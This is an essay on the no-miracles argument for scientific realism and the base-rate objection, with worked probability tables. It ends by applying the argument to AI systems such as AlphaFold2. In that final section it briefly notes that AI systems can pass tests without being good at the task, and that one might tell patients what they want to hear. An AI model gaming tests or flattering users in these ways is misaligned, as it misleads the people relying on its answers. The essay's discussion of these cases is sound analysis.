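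Devitt considers this difference beside the point, because he is defending realists only against the charge that they commit a particular fallacy. He accepts that their central claim, that a well-established theory has a high probability of being true, "needs support that it has not been given", so his reply mostly reclassifies the problem and does little to reduce it. He also thinks the no-miracles argument fails for other reasons, and he defends realism instead on the grounds that realism best explains the phenomena we observe.

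Dyck gives an example in which choosing a narrower population would help. Suppose a disease is rare overall, but epidemiologists discover that it mainly affects children of Scandinavian descent. A positive result for such a child can then be good evidence of illness. The epidemiologists learned which children were at risk by examining people who later developed all the symptoms, not from the test itself. Realists might similarly say that true theories are more common among modern theories because scientific methods have improved. To show this, they would need evidence about true theories that does not come from success alone.

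### Patients with symptoms

The calculation for the disease test also assumes that doctors picked the person at random. In *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, Henderson (2017) denies that we can assume this about scientific theories. Doctors usually test patients with symptoms, who have a higher prior probability of disease, so a positive result may well be correct.

Scientists don't test theories at random either. They use what they already know to choose promising ones, and Henderson thinks we have evidence that they choose well. She distinguishes a "local" argument, which infers a theory's truth from its success, from a "global" argument, which begins with the success of science as a whole. As Nyström explains, Henderson connects the two by treating the high overall success rate of science as evidence that scientists tend to select approximately true theories. Someone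 making the local argument can therefore start with a higher prior, as a doctor can when a patient has symptoms.

Florian Boge and Dyck both object that a tendency to select true theories tells us nothing definite about the prior. It could raise the prior from one tiny number to another. Suppose again that every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do. The table gives the probability that a successful theory is true, depending on how strongly scientists' methods favour true theories and on how rare true theories were among the candidates they could have chosen:

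| How many times selection multiplies the odds of truth | If 1 candidate in 1,000 is true | If 1 candidate in 1 million is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias towards truth) | 2% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2% |

In every row but the first, scientists are biased towards truth, as Henderson claims. But even a thousandfold bias is too little if true theories start out rare enough. The doctor with a symptomatic patient is in a better position because other doctors have followed many similar patients and recorded how many were ill.

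Henderson's evidence for the bias is also open to question. According to Dyck, she assumes that a high proportion of the theories scientists select are successful, but nobody has counted the failures. Even if the proportion is high, scientists may just be good at choosing theories that predict well, whether or not those theories are true. That would raise k among the theories they select and make success weaker evidence of truth.

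### From successful theories to successful scientists

In *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, Magnus (2011) explains that Eric Barnes's book *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008) distinguishes two things a realist might want to explain. One is the success of a particular theory, and Barnes agrees that this version of the no-miracles argument fails. The other is the success of scientists in endorsing theories whose predictions later come true. If scientists were only guessing, a long record of such successes would be a miracle, so they are probably reliable judges of theories. Their judgement depends on background theories they already accept, and its reliability would be hard to explain unless those theories were approximately true.

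Barnes thinks that good background theories lead to better methods, which lead to better theories. But this process must have started somewhere. The philosopher Richard Boyd, who had long defended a similar argument, thought early scientists were lucky to have theories good enough to build on. Barnes objects that this puts an unexplained miracle at the beginning. He prefers to explain the starting point by standards that everyone accepts. For example, William Bateson, an early champion of Mendel's genetics, trusted breeding experiments and the numerical analysis of their results, and in Barnes's view this trust did not depend on any scientific theory of the day.

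Magnus replies that breeding experiments still might not have worked. We can imagine a world where animals reproduce one way in cages and another in the wild. Any explanation has to stop at some fact it doesn't explain, so he thinks realists should admit that science began with a little luck. I find this persuasive, but a lucky start doesn't tell us how reliable the methods eventually became, so admitting it makes the later evidence more important.

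The later evidence is ambiguous because scientists' background theories might be right only about what people can observe. Barnes responds that we infer an unseen mouse from droppings and noises because the mouse is the simplest explanation, and that the same reasoning should lead us to believe in electrons. Magnus answers that someone can accept the inference to the mouse without accepting the inference to electrons. To extend a method from observable to unobservable things, we need a positive reason to think the two cases are alike.

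Magnus thinks a microscope can give us reason to believe in things too small to see. We can check that it correctly shows things visible to the naked eye, and this gives us reason to trust it when we point it at something smaller. He extends this reasoning to experts. If an expert is reliable on matters we can check, we have some reason to believe her on other matters, but only within her field. We may need beliefs about unobservable things to know where that field ends. An expert on viruses, for example, has less authority about bacteria, though viral and bacterial infections may look the same. Magnus concludes that trusting experts commits us to realism about some particular things, but not about science as a whole.

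Magnus remarks that his criticisms do not depend on base rates. But Barnes's argument does raise a base-rate question, about the share of scientists or scientific methods that are reliable rather than the share of theories that are true. If many people make predictions, some will do well by chance. So when we notice a scientist because her predictions came true, we also need to know how many others tried and failed, just as we do when we notice a theory because it succeeded.

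### How scientists found Neptune

In *Bayesian "No Miracle Argument" and the Priors of Truth*, Alai tries to quantify the reliability of scientific methods. He concentrates on improbable novel predictions. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet. Astronomers found Neptune less than one degree from that position. Alai calculates that a random guess would have a 2/360, or 1/180, chance of being within one degree on a given axis, and a 1/180 × 1/180 chance, about 0.00003, on both axes. For the prediction of the electron's magnetic moment, he puts the chance at one in a billion.

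Alai reasons that if the chance of a match is 0.00003, only about 3 possible hypotheses in 100,000 would lead to the right prediction. Astronomers could not have built their hypothesis to fit Neptune's position, because they did not know where Neptune was. They are also very unlikely to have found a successful hypothesis by picking at random, even if they tried several. Alai concludes that they must have used a reliable method, and thinks it works by finding true hypotheses, since true hypotheses have true consequences, including surprising ones.

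Alai also offers independent evidence that scientific methods lead to truth. Scientists check new instruments against older ones, and the oldest against direct observation. In Venice, Galileo asked bystanders to look through his telescope at Chioggia, a town across the lagoon that they knew from close up. Scientists could later check electron microscopes against optical ones. Alai argues that theories based on such evidence are often true, so the relevant prior is the share of true hypotheses among those that scientists propose, not among all conceivable ones. He rejects the anti-realist argument that the prior must be practically zero because infinitely many false hypotheses fit the same data. He replies that with a prior of zero, no evidence could support any hypothesis.

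Alai admits he can't measure the share of hypotheses that are true, so he cautiously assumes it is 2%. With P(S | T) = 1 and k = 0.00003, a hypothesis that correctly predicts Neptune's position is then 99.9% likely to be true. Even if only 1 hypothesis in 10,000 is true, the probability is still 77%. A second independent prediction of the same kind would raise it above 99.99%.

Alai answers Boge and Dyck's objection better than Henderson does. If k = 0.00003, a prior of about 0.00003 gives a posterior of 50%. Alai therefore doesn't need to know exactly how strong the bias towards truth is, only that it raises the prior above 3 in 100,000. But his argument depends heavily on whether k is really that small.

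The chance that a false theory would make the right prediction, k, may be much larger, because astronomers with a false theory would not pick a random point in the sky. The large planets all move in nearly the same plane, so an astronomer could have placed the new one there without any theory of gravity. If that fixed one of the two coordinates, the chance of guessing the other would be about 1 in 180. With this value of k, Alai's 2% prior gives a 79% probability that the theory is true, and his more pessimistic prior of 1 in 10,000 gives less than 2%. A false theory that shares the relevant part of the true one could have an even higher chance of predicting the position correctly.

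Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position, but physicists now explain gravity by the curvature of space and time, not by a force. Alai replies that a successful prediction confirms only the part of the theory that was essential to it. Here that part is the weaker claim that the masses of bodies affect their motion through some mechanism that approximately follows Newton's law under certain conditions. Physicists still accept that claim. But nobody in Le Verrier's time could have known that this was the part to keep, so the realists' argument gives less guidance about which parts of today's theories to believe.

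The historical evidence for Alai's prior raises a similar difficulty. He notes that astronomers proposed only two basic hypotheses about the solar system, one with the Earth at the centre and one with the Sun, and that one of them was true. Physicists proposed five or six models of the atom. He uses current theories to count the true hypotheses in such a list. An anti-realist who doubts that current theories of the atom are true will not accept the count.

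In an exchange with Alai, Dieks makes the related point that scientists might have a reliable method for finding hypotheses that predict correctly without being true. Alai answers that no such method exists. In his view, scientists can extend patterns they have already observed, but they need a true hypothesis to predict something of a radically new kind. If he is right, false hypotheses almost never make correct novel predictions. But this is the realist's original premise that k is low, and anti-realists can cite successful false theories against it.

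Alai concludes that the no-miracles argument is not decisive by itself because it needs a separate argument that the prior is well above zero, which is close to what Howson originally said.

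## Can a field's record of success supply the missing base rate?

Alai had to assume that a small share of scientists' hypotheses are true. In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed calculating that share from how often a field's theories succeed when scientists test them. Their method produces a base rate only for someone who already knows how often false theories succeed and which theories to count.

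### One theory or a whole field

Dawid and Hartmann think two different arguments share the name "no-miracles argument". The single-theory argument is that a particular theory, such as Fresnel's wave theory of light, is probably true because it has succeeded. The frequency-based argument starts from how many of the theories tested in a research field have succeeded. In their view, Howson refuted the single-theory argument but left out the part of the frequency-based argument that supplies the prior.

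They also think the frequency-based argument is the original one. Putnam wrote about the success of science rather than the success of one theory, and he can't have meant that every theory succeeds, so they read him as saying that theories in mature fields succeed often. Boyd was also impressed by how reliably scientific methods lead to theories that predict well, since a single success might be luck. Later writers often didn't distinguish the two arguments, and Psillos defended the single-theory argument against Howson.

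Dawid and Hartmann object to the single-theory argument because the realist picks the theory after seeing the results. If scientists have developed enough theories, a few false ones will probably make impressive predictions, and a realist who looks only at the successful theories can't tell whether this has happened.

### From the success rate to the prior

Suppose scientists in some field have tested 1,000 theories and 200 succeeded, a success rate of 0.20. Someone now proposes a new theory in the same field. Dawid and Hartmann's random-pick assumption is that, if we know nothing else about the new theory, we can treat it as a random pick from the field, so its chance of success is also 0.20.

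A theory that succeeds is either true or false. The law of total probability adds up the two possibilities:

P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + k × (1 − P(T))

Solving for the prior gives:

P(T) = (P(S) − k) / (P(S | T) − k)

Magnus and Callender solved the same equation to show that a realist who assumes a 0.9 chance of success has already assumed a prior of about 0.94. Dawid and Hartmann replaced the assumed chance of success with an observed rate, so the realist can learn the prior from the field's history.

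If every true theory succeeds and k is 0.05, a success rate of 0.20 gives a prior of 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16. In whole numbers, about 158 of the 1,000 theories are true and all of them succeed. About 42 of the 842 false theories succeed as well, which makes 200 successes in total. Since 158 of the 200 are true, a new theory that passes its test has a 79% chance of being true. A field with a success rate of 0.08 gives a less welcome result:

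| Success rate | True theories, in every 1,000 | False theories that succeed | Prior | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 158 | 42 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 32 | 48 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Henderson argued that scientists tend to select true theories, but did not give a figure for the prior probability. Dawid and Hartmann calculate one, and Nyström notes that Boge and Dyck both accept this difference between the two approaches.

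### How high must the success rate be?

A successful theory is more likely true than false if true theories account for more than half of the successes. When most theories are false, the false ones produce successes at a rate of about k. The true ones must produce at least as many again, so the success rate must exceed roughly 2k. If every true theory succeeds, the exact condition is:

P(S) > 2k / (1 + k)

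For k = 0.05 the threshold is 0.095, so a field with a success rate of 0.20 passes and one with a rate of 0.08 does not. A realist who wants to be 90% sure of a successful theory needs a field with a success rate of about 0.34, or about 0.51 to be 95% sure.

Assuming that every true theory succeeds weakens the realist's case. Suppose instead that only half of true theories succeed and the overall success rate is still 0.20. The formula then implies that 333 theories in 1,000 are true. Of these, 167 succeed, along with 33 of the 667 false ones, so a successful theory now has an 83% chance of being true, up from 79%. The chance rises because more theories must be true to produce the same number of successes, which leaves fewer false theories that could succeed by luck.

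Many philosophers avoided talking about success rates because most theories fail, and a realist who claimed otherwise would look foolish. Dawid and Hartmann show that this worry is exaggerated, because a low success rate is enough if k is even lower. They also point out that scientists develop many theories they don't find promising. Most of these are false and fail, so counting them lowers both the success rate and k. This hardly changes the chance that a successful theory is true, just as adding forgotten failures to Lewis's sample would hardly change it.

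### The same formula in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. To correct it, they subtract the false-positive rate from the share of positive results, then divide by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Dawid and Hartmann's formula for P(T) is the same, with theories in place of people.

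Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a study of HIV among pregnant participants in East Africa. Of the 225 who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Other researchers had compared a rapid test commonly used in the region with a more accurate laboratory test, and found that the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. After correcting for these errors, Edwards and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the participants had HIV, less than half the uncorrected figure.

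Their estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Much of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from a single error among 32 people. If the test had made no errors in that group, the corrected figure would be 5.7%. If it had made two, the formula would give a negative share of infected people, which is impossible. When the share of positive results is near the false-positive rate, a small mistake in estimating that rate can greatly change the result.

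An impossible answer shows, as Edwards and colleagues explain, that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed results, whatever the true share of ill people. Likewise, if only 3% of a field's theories succeed, and true theories succeed more often than false ones, then k, the share of false theories that succeed, can't be 5%.

Edwards and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to using the correction is a lack of good information about a test's errors. Epidemiologists get this information by giving the test to people whose condition they know from a better test. Even then, they must ask whether the error rates will be the same in the group they are studying. As Magnus and Callender pointed out, realists have no better test, so they can't measure k this way.

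### A lottery with one winner

Dawid and Hartmann use a lottery to explain why the number of attempts matters. The lottery has a million numbered tickets and one winning number. An observer accuses the winner of getting the number in advance from an employee, arguing that only fraud could explain the win because an honest buyer would have had a one-in-a-million chance.

If the organisers sold all the tickets, somebody was certain to win, with or without fraud. Suppose we initially think there is a 1% chance that an employee gave away the winning number. Any of the million buyers could have received it, so the prior probability that this buyer cheated is 1% divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million. His win multiplies that probability by about a million, which brings it back to 1%, the same as the probability of fraud before the draw.

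Suppose instead that the organisers sold only ten tickets. Without fraud, the chance that one of them would win was only 1 in 100,000, but fraud made a win certain. The win therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by 100,000, raising a 1% prior to about 99.9%. The winner's own chance of winning honestly was one in a million in both lotteries, so the evidence differs only because far fewer people bought tickets in this one.

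In the scientific case, each lottery ticket is a theory, and a win is a successful prediction that a false theory would have only a one-in-a-million chance of making. If scientists have developed a million theories, we should expect about one such success even if all the theories are false. If they have developed only ten, a single success is very surprising unless one of the theories is true. Dawid and Hartmann conclude that even one success can support a frequency-based argument, as long as we know how many theories could have succeeded.

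This goes too far, because the answer still depends on the prior after one success. If we had given fraud a prior of one in a million instead of 1%, a win in the ten-ticket lottery would raise it to only about 9%. Dawid and Hartmann partly admit this, saying that only further lotteries with too many winners could convince someone who firmly believes the organisers are honest, and that a realist must likewise be ready to wait for more striking predictions. If none came, we would eventually have to treat the first one as a fluke.

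Dawid and Hartmann use repetition to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. Scientists begin with different priors but usually end up agreeing because they can keep testing. Similarly, each new theory in a field adds another result to the success rate, so an anti-realist who thinks there is too little evidence can wait for more. The single-theory argument provides no such series of results, because a theory makes only the predictions it happens to imply. For the same reason, Dawid and Hartmann reject Menke's proposal to rely on theories with several successes.

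### Is a new theory like the old ones?

All of this depends on the random-pick assumption. In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) doubts that we can infer a new theory's chance of success from the record of other theories in its field. He imagines weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have been somewhat successful and are joined by a new, untested forecaster. We know only that she also talks about the weather. Before expecting her to be somewhat successful too, we would want to know whether she uses the same methods, shares the others' beliefs or has worked with them. Without such information, Boge thinks, we may "remain far more skeptical" (quoted in Nyström).

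Boge doubts the inference in science because a new theory can make novel predictions where it disagrees with older ones, and the older theories' success seems least relevant there. The success of Newtonian mechanics and special relativity did not show that general relativity would be right where it differed from Newton. Physicists also considered many alternatives to general relativity, and the same success rate would have led them to expect these to succeed too.

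Nyström answers by explaining how the record of old theories can affect our expectations about a new one. We start out unsure what share of a field's past, present and future theories are successful, so we give each possible share a probability. The chance that a new theory succeeds is the average of these shares, weighted by their probabilities. Each time a theory succeeds, the shares above this average become more probable and those below it less probable.

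Suppose, for simplicity, that a field's success rate is either 10% or 60%, and that a sceptic thinks the lower rate is 90% likely. She then expects the next theory to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 15%. If it succeeds, her probability for the higher rate rises from 10% to 40%, because a success is four times as likely at that rate as she expected (60% rather than 15%). She now gives the following theory a 30% chance of success. A second success would raise her estimate for the next theory to 50%, and three failures in a row after that would lower it to about 23%.

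The sceptic treats each theory as a random pick from the same field, without assuming that the theories resemble each other in content. This also answers Boge's claim that this kind of learning requires the hypothesis to entail the evidence. The success of earlier theories can make the next theory's success more probable, even though the next theory's success doesn't entail that the earlier ones succeeded.

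Nyström sees nothing wrong with expecting a rival of general relativity to succeed and then finding that it fails. If the rivals had failed one after another, physicists would have lowered their expectations for the field, and perhaps concluded that its early success was a fluke, but their earlier expectations could still have been reasonable.

Nyström accepts that we may sometimes know something that makes a new theory atypical of its field. He thinks the anti-realist then has to say what this is and show that it makes the theory less likely to succeed. The difference might instead make success more likely, for example if scientific methods have improved.

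Boge's example shows that the random-pick assumption needs justification, and Nyström shows that making it can be rational. But scientists usually know more about a new theory than which field it belongs to. They know who proposed it, which established results it keeps and how far it departs from them. Once they adjust the field's success rate for these facts, they rely partly on their judgement of the particular theory, and a realist and an anti-realist may judge it differently. The assumption is therefore most useful in a field whose methods have changed little and whose theories are hard to rank before testing.

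### Nuclear models that cannot all be true

Boge's other challenge concerns fields where successful theories contradict one another, and his main example is nuclear physics. The liquid-drop model assumes that the protons and neutrons in a nucleus interact strongly, so that the nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. The shell model assumes that they hardly interact and move almost freely in orbits. The shell model correctly predicts the "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus unusually stable, while the liquid-drop model correctly predicts how a whole nucleus can oscillate.

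A realist might say that each model is right in the part that produces its predictions. Boge replies that those parts contradict each other. The liquid-drop model has to assume that the particles interact strongly to make its predictions, while the shell model has to assume that they don't.

Boge groups a field's theories into classes so that theories in the same class are compatible and theories in different classes contradict each other. At most one class can contain approximately true theories. If there are ten classes and we have no reason to favour any of them, the probability that a given theory is true is at most 1 in 10. Even if every true theory succeeds and k is 0.05, the expected success rate is then at most:

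0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

Suppose that 20% of the theories in this field succeed. Dawid and Hartmann's formula then gives a prior of 0.16, which is above the limit of 0.1 set by the ten classes, so at least one assumption must be wrong. If we trust the observed success rate and the limit on the prior, k must be at least 0.11, more than twice the assumed value. A successful theory is then no more likely to be true than false.

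The conflict becomes worse as the success rate rises. Boge counted about 15 classes in nuclear physics, though in later work he assumed there were between two and four. The table gives the limits for several numbers of classes, with an invented success rate of 60% in the last two columns:

| Rival classes | Highest possible prior | Highest success rate if k = 0.05 | Lowest possible k if 60% succeed | Highest chance that a successful theory is true if 60% succeed |
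|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 20% | 83% |
| 4 | 25% | 29% | 47% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 56% | 17% |
| 15 | 7% | 11% | 57% | 11% |

A realist who relies on the 2k rule would see a success rate of 60% as very favorable, but Boge takes it as evidence that false theories succeed easily, on the grounds that there are too few true theories to account for so much success.

Nyström accepts the arithmetic but denies that it refutes Dawid and Hartmann. They claimed only that *if* k is small and the success rate is high enough, the prior can't be arbitrarily low. When many incompatible theories succeed, we can keep expecting success and give up the assumption that k is small. An anti-realist who accepts the pessimistic induction already does this, since he expects science to keep producing successful but false theories. Nyström also questions how many fields contain a large number of incompatible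 classes, and Boge himself later wrote that such fields are probably rare.

This reply keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't help realists in nuclear physics. They also need k to be small, and Boge has given a reason to think that it is large there.

A better answer for realists is to question the limit on the prior. Boge divides the probability equally among the classes, which is reasonable only if nothing favours one class over another. If 40% of a field's theories belong to one class, and that class is the right one, as many as 40% of the theories could be true, however many rival classes there are. Physicists might also have evidence that one approach will eventually explain the successes of the others. But a realist who says this about nuclear physics has to argue for a particular class of models, and the field's overall success rate won't identify the right one.

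### Does it matter how long theories last?

A field's record includes how long its theories have lasted, as well as their successes and failures. Some fields have kept the same basic theories for decades, while others replace them often. In *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, Sprenger (2015) uses this difference to strengthen the no-miracles argument in some fields, without claiming that it works in all of them.

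Sprenger doesn't try to show that a theory is true. He considers the weaker claim that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable matters is correct. He begins with the simple calculation from success alone and finds it unpromising, because false theories often predict well. Newtonian mechanics is one example, and another is the Lotka–Volterra model of how populations of predators and prey rise and fall. He therefore suggests that k may be as high as 1/4. A successful theory is then probably adequate only if its prior was above 1/5. (Sprenger gives 1/3, but 1/5 is what follows from his own inequality.)

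His second piece of evidence is that the field has had no major change of theory for some 30 to 50 years. This could indicate how many alternatives to the theory, including ones nobody has thought of yet, fit the existing data but predict different results in future experiments. If there are many, the current theory is less likely to be the right one, and scientists are more likely to find a rival that displaces it. A long period without change therefore suggests that there are few alternatives, which makes it more likely that the current theory is adequate.

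Sprenger turns this into a calculation with three main assumptions. If there are *j* alternatives, the current theory has a 1 in *j* + 1 chance of being adequate, since scientists have no reason to prefer it to the others. The chance that the field stays stable is also 1 in *j* + 1. Finally, each time we find an alternative, the chance that there is yet another stays the same. The result then depends only on k and on the probability that there are no alternatives at all. The table applies these assumptions with k = 1/4:

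| Probability that there are no alternatives | Prior probability that the theory is adequate | After it succeeds | After it succeeds and the field stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 55% |

Stability makes a great difference, especially to someone who begins with a low prior. Sprenger finds that if there is at least a 10% chance that the theory has no alternatives, the theory is probably adequate even if k is very high. The model still needs a prior, but this is a guess about how many alternatives exist rather than a direct guess about the theory. The second column follows from that guess.

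The weakest assumption is the one that links stability to the number of alternatives. Scientists might keep a theory because they are conservative, because their training makes rivals hard to imagine, or because nobody will fund a search for rivals. A field could then remain stable even if there were many alternatives. Sprenger tries a second version in which the probability of stability falls more slowly as alternatives increase, and he gets similar results. But he concedes that if scientists are very reluctant to abandon their best theory, the argument is about as weak as it was with success alone.

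It can also be hard to say whether a field has been stable. Ludwig Fahrbach, whose work inspired the model, argues that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950 and that fundamental theories such as the periodic table and evolution have not changed greatly since then. The examples in Laudan's list are older, from when scientists did far less research. Yet Sprenger notes that biologists still disagree about what "fitness" and "natural selection" mean, although the basic principles of evolutionary theory have stayed the same. This could count as stability or as gradual theory change.

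Sprenger concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether the no-miracles argument works for science as a whole. The argument may be strong in a stable field with few plausible alternative theories and weak in a field where theories are often replaced. This view is close to Magnus and Callender's preference for retail arguments. It also explains why realists, who tend to think about stable fields, and anti-realists, who tend to think about volatile ones, rarely persuade each other.

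The model concerns only what is observable, so van Fraassen could accept its conclusion without becoming a realist. Boge considers this a serious limitation in quantum physics. If only large objects such as measuring devices count as observable, an empirically adequate quantum theory could be wrong about particles, which realists most want to know about.

### What realists still have to prove

Dawid and Hartmann acknowledge they have not shown that realism is true. A realist who uses their argument still has to justify a small k and show that enough theories succeed.

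Magnus and Callender's doubts about counting theories apply to the success rate too, and calculating it also requires deciding where a field begins and ends. Dawid and Hartmann think a realist usually relies on her knowledge of the field's history and on how far its scientists trust their theories, and they don't expect her to count every theory. Nyström adds that a range may be enough. If the success rate is between 15% and 30% and k is no more than 5%, for example, a successful theory has at least a 70% chance of being true. But even a rough range requires some idea of how many theories failed, and historians are least likely to have recorded those.

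The success rate and k must also refer to the same kind of success. Suppose 20% of theories pass fairly easy tests that false theories pass 15% of the time. The formula gives a prior of about 6%. If a realist combines the same 20% with a k of 0.1%, taken from much harder tests such as the prediction of the electron's magnetic moment, she gets a prior of about 20%. That figure is meaningless, because hardly any of the theories counted in the success rate faced the harder tests.

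Even a perfect count would leave k unknown. The table gives the results for a field where exactly 20% of theories succeed, assuming again that all true theories do:

| False-success rate (k) | Share of theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 96% |
| 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 10% | 11% | 56% |
| 15% | 6% | 29% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

Dyck expects k to be higher than usual among the theories scientists choose to test, and he thinks it "far from obvious" that the success rate of these theories is more than twice k. He still thinks historical research on these rates is perhaps the best way forward for realists who want to argue from probabilities.

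Further tests won't settle the matter either. They can bring a realist and an anti-realist to agree that 20% of a field's theories succeed, but every row of the table predicts that rate. To choose between the rows, the two need to know how many of the successful theories are false, and they disagree about that because they disagree about realism.

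## Does the same argument, and the same objection, apply to AI systems?

Philosophers have restated the no-miracles argument for AI systems, and the base-rate objection applies to their version for the same reason it applies to the original. But an AI system's success is easier to check than a theory's, because people can often find out how the system passed a test, while realists and anti-realists can't agree on which successful theories are false. Recent audits have found several ways for a system to do well on a test without being good at the task.

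### The argument from AlphaFold

A scientist can write down what a theory claims, but a machine-learning system usually contains no written claims about its subject, only a large set of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted to fit training data. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) ask whether the success of such a system still shows that it has captured something true about the world.

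Their main example is AlphaFold2, which DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Proteins with a common evolutionary origin tend to fold similarly, so the system compares the sequence with those of related proteins. It uses this comparison and a template from a database of known structures to form a hypothesis, which it then refines repeatedly. AlphaFold2 competed in CASP14, one round of a biennial competition that compares such predictions with structures found by experiment. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), while the runner-up's was 2.8.

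Rowbottom and colleagues argue that AlphaFold2 would very probably be this successful if it represented proteins accurately. It would be much less likely to succeed if it systematically misrepresented them, for example by proposing shapes that break the rules of geometry. A realist would conclude that it probably represents them accurately.

Rowbottom and colleagues replace truth with accuracy, because one might object that only statements can be true and AlphaFold2 contains none. Accuracy comes in degrees, and even a map can have it. Some philosophers also hold that nothing represents anything unless somebody intends it to. But on the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, brains represent things because of how they work and what causes their states, and a neural network could do the same.

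Scientists rarely predict anything from a theory alone. To find Neptune, Le Verrier also needed observations, an idealised model of the solar system and a rule about the spacing of the planets that is far from true in general. This is a reply to the further worry that no part of AlphaFold2 is recognisably a theory. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that success supports the overall accuracy of everything that went into the prediction, whether that is a physicist's equations or the internal workings of a neural network.

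Rowbottom and colleagues reject the idea that AlphaFold2 succeeds simply because its developers trained it until it did. They argue that training explains how the developers obtained a successful system, but not why the finished system predicts well, which would need explaining even if the system had appeared on DeepMind's servers from nowhere.

They conclude only that if the standard no-miracles argument is sound, then so is the AI version. They point out that an anti-realist could argue in reverse that the AI version is absurd, so the standard argument must be faulty too.

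### The base rate is still missing

Rowbottom and colleagues accept that the single-theory argument commits the base-rate fallacy, so they adapt Dawid and Hartmann's frequency-based argument instead. They illustrate it with a field where 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones succeed, and where 30% of all theories succeed. These rates imply a prior of 25%, so a successful theory has a 75% chance of being true.

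The AI version also includes the share of AI systems in a domain that have succeeded. But Rowbottom and colleagues give no figure for this share and say only that it is "natural to think" that accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually don't. The share matters because if 15% of the systems succeeded instead of 30%, the prior probability that a system is accurate would be about 6%, and a successful system would have only a 38% chance of being accurate.

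So the base-rate objection also applies to the conditional. If realists can't say how common true theories are, their argument doesn't support the one about AI. Even if they could, the AI version would need its own figures, because we can't infer the share of accurate protein predictors from the share of true theories in physics. Rowbottom and colleagues show that the two arguments have the same form, but that isn't enough to support their conditional. Whether an argument of this form is sound depends on the numbers, which may be favourable in one field and unfavourable in another, as Sprenger concluded about the sciences.

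The base rate also depends on which systems we count. Rowbottom and colleagues consider the predictive AI systems that scientists use. Scientists mostly use systems that have already predicted well, so this population resembles the hospital ward that admits only people with positive tests. A better population would be all the systems that developers built for a task, including those they abandoned. Competitions such as CASP help because the organisers score the losing entries as well as the winner. But a team may discard many versions before it enters, and outsiders don't usually learn how many.

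### Does success show what is inside a system?

The proponents of the AI argument have since changed it. In the abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the speaker admits two doubts about the earlier claim that the AI version is at least as plausible as the original. *Explaining AI's successes* then replaces representations with "quasi-representations", which are things that would be representations if they were also about something. Every representation is a quasi-representation, so the new conclusion is at least as probable as the old one, both before and after a system succeeds. But its probability still depends on a prior that nobody has supplied.

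Other philosophers disagree about what a successful network contains. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that these systems often do have adequate internal models that track real regularities, though their understanding is less explicit and less unified than a scientist would want. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a general-purpose network can predict accurately without being a scientific representation at all. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and scientists feed in data and read off the result without an agreed way of matching the parts of the network to the parts of what it predicts.

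Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers built in knowledge of the subject. He thinks this gives scientists some reason to believe that the network tracks real structure, though later evidence could overturn it. AlphaFold2 seems to qualify, because its design includes geometric constraints and the idea that related proteins fold alike. In Bayesian terms, such a design gives a reason, independent of the system's success, for a higher prior. Kieval doesn't say how much higher, so his proposal faces the same difficulty as Henderson's claim that scientists tend to choose true theories.

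The false-success rate, k, also depends on what we want to infer. Some image-recognition networks identify objects about as well as people do, and many researchers have supposed that they do it in a similar way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, discusses an article in which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for this remarkably weak. A network that worked quite differently from human vision might also have matched human scores. So the scores may be good evidence that a network can recognise objects but poor evidence that it does so as people do.

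### From accurate representation to reliable claims

Concluding that a system represents its subject accurately is different from concluding that its claims are reliable. A system could have an accurate internal model of a disease and still tell patients what they want to hear. A table that lists the right answers to a set of questions is perfectly reliable for those questions, but it needn't contain a model of anything.

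Someone deciding whether to believe an AI system's answer needs to know whether its claims are reliable. An empiricist like van Fraassen could accept that they are without taking any view of what is inside the system. The terms of the no-miracles argument translate as follows:

| Argument about theories | Argument about AI systems |
|---|---|
| A theory | One version of an AI system, with its instructions and tools |
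| The theory is approximately true | The system is reliable: its claims in a stated class are correct at or above a stated rate |
| It predicts novel facts | It passes a test whose answers nobody used in building it |
| All the theories scientists have tested in a field | All the candidate systems that developers have built for a task |
| k: the share of false theories that succeed | k: the share of unreliable systems that pass |

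Some parts of the argument are easier to apply to AI systems than to scientific theories. Approximate truth has no agreed threshold, but anyone who calls a system reliable can state the success rate required. A tester can also try to measure k, the rate at which unreliable systems pass the test, by giving it to systems already known to be unreliable, while realists have no equivalent way to measure k for theories.

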